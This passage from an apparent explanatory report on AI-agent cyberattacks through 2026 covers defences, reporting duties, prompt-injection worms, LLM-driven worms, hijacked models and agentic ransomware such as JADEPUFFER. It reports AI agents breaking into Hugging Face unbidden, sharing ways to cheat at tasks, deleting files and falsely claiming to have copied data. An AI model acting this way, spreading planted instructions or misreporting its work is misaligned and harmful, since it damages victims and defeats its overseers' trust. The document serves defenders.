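| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
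| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which lowered its success rate by about a tenth. If success in real attacks fell by the same proportion, a breach that cost $50 in model use would now cost about $56, which would protect hardly anyone. The released model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3, probably because finding flaws draws on the same skills as writing software. An attacker who wanted a more capable model could use DeepSeek's.

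The method has one advantage over training a model to refuse. Refusals are easy to remove once the weights are public, but anyone who wanted the missing knowledge back would have to train the model on it.

### What organizations can limit

Organizations can make a break-in less likely to succeed or less rewarding, even though they can't control which models attackers use. Most of the recommended measures predate AI agents. The table matches these measures with documented cases. Its judgments about what would have helped are inferences from the published accounts.

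| Measure | Main advantage it reduces | Where it would have helped | Where it would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions for agents and connected services | Leverage | Salesloft Drift, because narrower tokens would have opened fewer records | The Cairn campaign, which attacked websites directly |
| Human approval for irreversible actions | Leverage | The matplotlib agent's post about Scott Shambaugh | Salesloft Drift, because the thieves used the tokens without the agent |
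| A second login check | Scale | The 600 firewalls with weak passwords | The Railway phishing campaign, because victims approved the login themselves |
| Faster patching | Scale | The PaperCut campaign, which began four days after disclosure | The first attacks on PaperCut, which came before a fix |
| Quicker containment | Scale and leverage | Hugging Face, where the agents had a weekend | The network where the PaperCut attackers took central control within minutes |

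Limits on permissions can include limits on spending. In October 2026 an attacker broke into accounts at OpenCode, an AI coding platform. Forlini reports that the breach affected 1.4% of users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700. A low spending cap would have reduced those losses and the million-dollar bills that some companies received after attackers hijacked their cloud accounts.

Human approval works only if people have time to consider each request. An employee who must approve every file an agent opens will soon approve everything, so it makes sense to require approval only for actions such as deleting data, paying money or publishing something. In the Nx attack, coding assistants mostly read files, which does no damage until the data leaves the computer, so approval for sending data out would have been more useful than approval for deleting it. A record of who approved what also reduces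 ambiguity afterwards.

Organizations would need to patch much faster. One that took the median 43 days to install a fix would have been almost six weeks late for the PaperCut campaign. Anthropic advises organizations to shorten their testing of fixes, but a hospital that installs an untested update may break something its patients depend on. A second login check and careful default settings help in the meantime because they don't depend on any one fix.

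The time defenders had to contain an attack varied widely. The Cairn agents typically took 23 hours to break in and left many failed attempts in the logs, so a company that read its alerts daily had some chance of stopping them. A ShinyHunters affiliate took about three hours to take control of a victim's cloud systems. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

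In the formula from the first section, patching and login checks lower an attacker's chance of success (p), while narrower permissions lower the value of what an intruder can take (V). Lowering p alone may not deter an attacker whose attempts cost $4 each. Halving the Cairn agents' success rate would have raised the cost of a breach from $50 to $100, which is still little compared with what many shops are worth to a card thief. It would still have been worth doing because it would have halved the number of victims.

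### Warnings, official guidance and limits on access

Governments mostly responded with warnings at first. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a letter asking governments to coordinate and fund defense. They also called on AI labs to give their best models to hospitals and infrastructure providers, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026).

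Official guidance on agents mostly covers those that organizations run themselves. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised designers to assume that prompt injection may never be fully fixed and to limit what a misled model can do. For example, a model that processes outsiders' emails should not have access to sensitive tools. Such limits reduce attackers' leverage and follow the same principle as the remedy for Hardy's compiler. The Spanish data protection authority's guidance on memory and logs also applies to an organization's own agents. Against attackers' agents, the British agency recommends basic security and AI-assisted defense.

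Government testing helps defenders judge how much time they have. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of a leading closed model from February 2026, four months before GLM-5.2's release. That gap agrees with AISI's shorter estimate. CAISI later found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2.

In June the United States also used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards against hacking. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol as well. China's draft export controls, published in October, would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that search for flaws. Such rules can delay attackers who depend on a company's service, but they can't stop people from using model weights they have already downloaded.

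### Duties to report incidents

Existing reporting duties usually cover attacks by agents, because they depend on what happened to the data or service, not on what kind of intruder caused it. The Spanish authority, for example, learned of its first case blamed on an autonomous agent through the European duty to report breaches of personal data. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, organizations in important sectors must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and say, where applicable, whether they suspect a malicious act. An organization in Hugging Face's position would have reported such a suspicion in good faith, but the suspicion would have been wrong.

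These duties fall on victims, who often have the least evidence of intent. Duties on the companies that build or run agents are narrower. California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report certain "critical safety incidents", but it defines these mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so it is unclear whether it would count.

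A broader duty to report escaped agents could reduce ambiguity by helping victims find out whom to contact. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI did not connect its test with the break-in until after Hugging Face had announced it.

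## Attack patterns proposed or tested but not reported in use by December 2026

Defenders also have to prepare for attacks that nobody has yet reported in use. Some have worked in tests, and others have only been proposed. An attack can move from testing to real use quickly. Ransomware run by a model was a university experiment in August 2025, and a security company reported a real case less than a year later.

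### Instructions that copy themselves

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. In 2024, researchers tested whether a piece of text could spread the same way among AI email assistants. They called the text Morris II, after the worm that Robert Morris released in 1988. It was meant to make an assistant do something harmful and copy the text into an outgoing email, which another assistant might then read.

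The test used 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In one setup, about one in five emails the assistants generated compromised a new assistant. In a longer test, the malicious text had to survive 20 steps from one assistant to the next. It copied itself and did its harm almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

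Whether such text would spread outside a laboratory depends on how many new assistants each infected one infects. Suppose an infected assistant sends 20 emails before anyone notices, and each email has a one-in-five chance of infecting a vulnerable assistant that receives it. If every recipient has a vulnerable assistant, each infection leads to an average of four more and the worm spreads. If only one recipient in ten has one, the average is 0.4 and the worm dies out.

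Prompt injection worms may not have appeared yet because too few people let agents read their messages. In his August 2026 essay *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Miessler imagines attackers who already have target lists but are waiting for more people to do so. He expects that to happen in late 2026 or early 2027. The essay is a forecast, and he doesn't identify any such attackers.

Later tests came closer to the way people use agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits a study called Prompt Infection with showing that instructions can also pass directly between models that work together. *AgentWorm* (2026) calls the Morris II setting a "toy" one and argues that earlier infections ended once the poisoned message left the assistant's context. It reports that researchers started a lasting infection that spread among agents in a "production-scale ecosystem".

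Håkon Måløy demonstrated a slower version in July 2026 (*AI Worming through Word*, described by Willison, 2026). Hidden instructions in one document could lead Microsoft's Copilot for Word to copy them into another. They spread only when a person uses the infected document as a source for a new one.

OpenAI found self-copying instructions with GPT-Red, an automated system that looks for weaknesses in the company's own models. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that agents copied the instructions into emails, files and code comments. One agent also deleted a folder of reports. All of this happened in simulations. In OpenAI's examples, a single agent copies the instructions, but no second agent reads the copy and passes it on. OpenAI discovered the instructions on June 27, 2026, published the finding about three months later, and began training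 future models to resist such text.

Warning the agents is a simpler defense that may also help. Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss university, studied text that spreads through the standing instruction files that agents reread. A one-paragraph warning cut the spread to nearly zero, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). A warning can stop a worm without working every time, as long as each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average. An attacker who knew the warning might still write text to overcome it.

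In October 2026, *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) still presented AI worms as a new threat, more than two years after Morris II. Documenting this kind of spread would require records from at least two organizations, showing that the first organization's agent sent the text and that the second's obeyed it and sent it on. Finding the text in one company's inbox would establish only an attempt.

### Worms with a model of their own

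Morris II is text that spreads by attacking language models. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested a different kind of worm, which uses a language model to break into machines. The model examines each new machine and decides how to attack it, while an ordinary worm repeats whatever attack its programmer gave it. The paper reports that the worm spread across a realistic test network using only an open-weight model that the researchers ran themselves. No provider could have monitored that model or shut it off, whereas Google was able to shut off the resources behind the Android spyware PROMPTSPY.

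Two news articles covered AI worms in June 2026. Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, reported that the makers of one prototype hoped it would help the world prepare. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, noted that some experts saw no cause for panic.

A test network has no staff who notice a slow server and unplug it. If each infected machine has to run the model, many ordinary office computers may be too weak to spread the worm. Documenting such a worm in use would require copies from several victims and evidence that the copy at one victim attacked the next without an operator.

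The closest reported case is an agent that takes over other people's AI systems. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes it as designed to carry out a full attack without human intervention. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attackers used hijacked models to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Researchers nicknamed the agent Skynet, and its goals included recruiting more AI systems, according to *惡意AI代理啟動「天網模式」 鎖定外洩大型語言模型發動資安攻擊* (商傳媒, Taiwan, 2026). The agent's instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without supervision, more than five times the number of actions OpenAI's agents took at Hugging Face.

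That limit is what the operator permitted, and the agent may never have come near it. Symantec's decoys received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but these reports don't give the number of victims. They also don't establish that any hijacked system took over another by itself. If every takeover started from the attackers' own agent, this was automated LLMjacking rather than a worm.

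### How a university prototype became "the first AI-powered ransomware"

On August 25, 2025, researchers at the security company ESET found an unfamiliar program on the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, according to ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team. The program used an open-weight model from OpenAI to write scripts that searched a computer, copied selected files out and locked them. ESET (2025) named it PromptLock and called it the first known AI-powered ransomware.

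PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, and his colleagues built it to find out whether a language model could run a ransomware attack by itself. They uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, and ESET found it there without knowing its origin, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) reports that its prototype could go from searching a computer to writing a ransom note tailored to the victim, even with modest open-weight models. The prototype could not move to other computers or keep its access, and it had only limited ways of avoiding detection. A criminal attacking a company would usually need all three abilities, so the test covered the last stages of an attack better than the middle ones.

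ESET's error was smaller than some retellings suggest. ESET wrote that PromptLock had not appeared in actual attacks and was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. ThaiCERT repeated this caution on August 28. But the Tom's Hardware article *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* reported that ESET had claimed to find the program "in the wild", which normally means in use by attackers.

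Accounts differ slightly on when the confusion ended. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* dates the discovery of the program's origin to two days after ESET's announcement, while ESET dated its update September 3, about a week after the announcement. ESET still maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is a defensible description of the code, but nobody had used the code to demand a ransom.

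The prototype also appears in a public record of AI incidents. The entry, OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), correctly identifies the makers and notes that the program had caused no actual harm. But anyone who counts entries without reading them will add a university experiment to a total that includes real attacks.

The PromptLock sample on VirusTotal was easy to mistake for evidence of an attack. Criminals, researchers and defenders all upload files there, so a sample shows only that someone uploaded a program. To establish that an attack occurred, an investigator also needs evidence of a victim.

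### The case that followed

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a report from the cloud security company Sysdig, describes a real case from July 2026 that the company considers the first documented "agentic ransomware". An agent entered a server used for building AI applications and then attacked its main target, a separate production database server. It locked 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and entire databases, and left a ransom note.

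Sysdig has good evidence that a model did this. The agent's commands contained comments that explained its choice of targets. When a login failed, it worked out the probable cause and sent a suitable correction 31 seconds later. It also acted on text that someone had planted on the first server. The planted text suggests that this server was a decoy, which would explain how Sysdig captured so many of the agent's commands.

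The evidence that the agent worked without help is weaker. Sysdig could not see the operator's instructions and doesn't know where the agent got the database server's password. A person may have chosen the target and supplied the password in advance.

The extortion also went wrong. According to Clark, the agent created a random key to lock the records, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's technical documentation, but it also belongs to a working wallet. Either the operator controls that wallet, or the model repeated the address from its training data and any ransom would have gone to a stranger. The agent claimed to have copied the databases elsewhere before deleting them, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

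Ransomware run by an agent is a documented pattern because of JADEPUFFER, even though nobody is known to have profited. There is less evidence for NYU's design, in which the ransomware program itself requests new scripts from a model. That design would become documented if investigators recovered such a program from an organization that had received a ransom demand.

Fully automated ransomware still seems to have been unusual at the end of 2026. In November, *3AM Hits European Schools*, a report by Baciu of the security company Bitdefender, described an attack carried out partly by a person at the keyboard and partly by an agent. It was the first such mixed case Bitdefender had investigated.

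### Four patterns without a documented case

Four other patterns remain speculative. Each has a precedent that resembles it in part.

| Pattern | Nearest reported case | What would make it documented |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents attack one organization through several channels | Hephaestus used more than a dozen specialized agents for break-ins | Records that tie, for example, a false job application, a phone call and a break-in to one system of agents |
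| Agents at different companies secretly coordinate | OpenAI's agents exchanged messages with one another | Logs from two companies that show their agents pursuing a shared hidden goal |
| An attacker blames an "agent error" | OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute truthfully reported unintended attacks | Private records that show the operator ordered the attack and planned the excuse |
| An attacker imitates someone else's agents to frame them | Thieves ran agents on other people's AI accounts | Evidence that the attacker chose whom investigators would blame |

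An attack through several channels would resemble the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues described, with a company as the target instead of public opinion. Separate reports document criminals using AI for phishing, false job applications and break-ins. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together, but they all used technical routes, and no attacker had sent them. Nobody has reported agents combining channels, for example by using a finance employee's answers on the phone to decide what to look for on the company's network.

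Secret coordination across companies could mean that one attacker controls agents in several places, which would be an extension of ordinary hacking, or that agents start cooperating without anyone's instructions. In 2026, investigators found that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki to share ways of cheating at their tasks, according to *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 极客公园. The case showed that agents can leave each other useful information, but it is not evidence of a hidden agreement between different companies' agents, because these agents belonged to one company and posted publicly.

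In a staged agent error, the attacker would admit owning the agent and deny only that the harm was intended. This differs from the older idea, in Brundage and colleagues' 2018 report, of using a machine to stay away from the scene. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no one has staged such an error, because a successful one would be recorded as an accident. The opposite mistake happened with PromptLock, a test that was recorded as an attack.

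Attempts to frame an innocent party would also be hard to count. Attackers have tried this with conventional software, as the false clues in the malware from the 2018 Winter Olympics show. With agents, stolen accounts and hijacked models already lead investigators to innocent people, but the thieves' known aims were computing power and data. An investigator who traced an attack to a company's account would therefore have more reason to suspect that the account was stolen than that someone planned to discredit the company.

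### Reasons these patterns may stay rare

One reason for skepticism is that simpler methods work, as the theft of Drift's tokens showed. This is a strong argument against prompt worms and elaborate deceptions, but a weaker one against unattended agents, which can use simple methods too. JADEPUFFER, for example, relied on years-old flaws and an unchanged default setting. The Cairn operator of autumn 2026 could have used conventional mass attacks but chose agents.

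Unattended agents are also noisy, as Google noted about exploit_agent. The Cairn agents still got into more than 100 companies, so noise did not protect organizations that weren't watching or couldn't respond in time. Noise would be a bigger problem for a worm, since every copy gives another defender a chance to notice it and warn the others. An attack on one company through several channels would have a similar weakness, because each extra channel involves more employees who might report something odd.

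The third objection is that criminals want predictable results. The Cairn campaign suggests that they can accept unpredictability while breaking in, when a failure costs a few dollars and the agent can move on. JADEPUFFER shows how much more an error can cost at the end of an attack. If a gang cannot unlock its victims' data, later victims will refuse to pay, and if it gives the wrong payment address, it loses the ransom. Criminals therefore have a reason to keep people involved in collecting money even if they leave break-ins to agents.

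Worms are even less predictable, because their operators can't choose who receives the next copy. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, which the United States attributed to North Korea, locked files on more than 200,000 computers and collected roughly $140,000 in ransom, or about 70 cents per computer. Such low returns may deter a criminal gang, but they would not deter someone who wanted to cause disruption.
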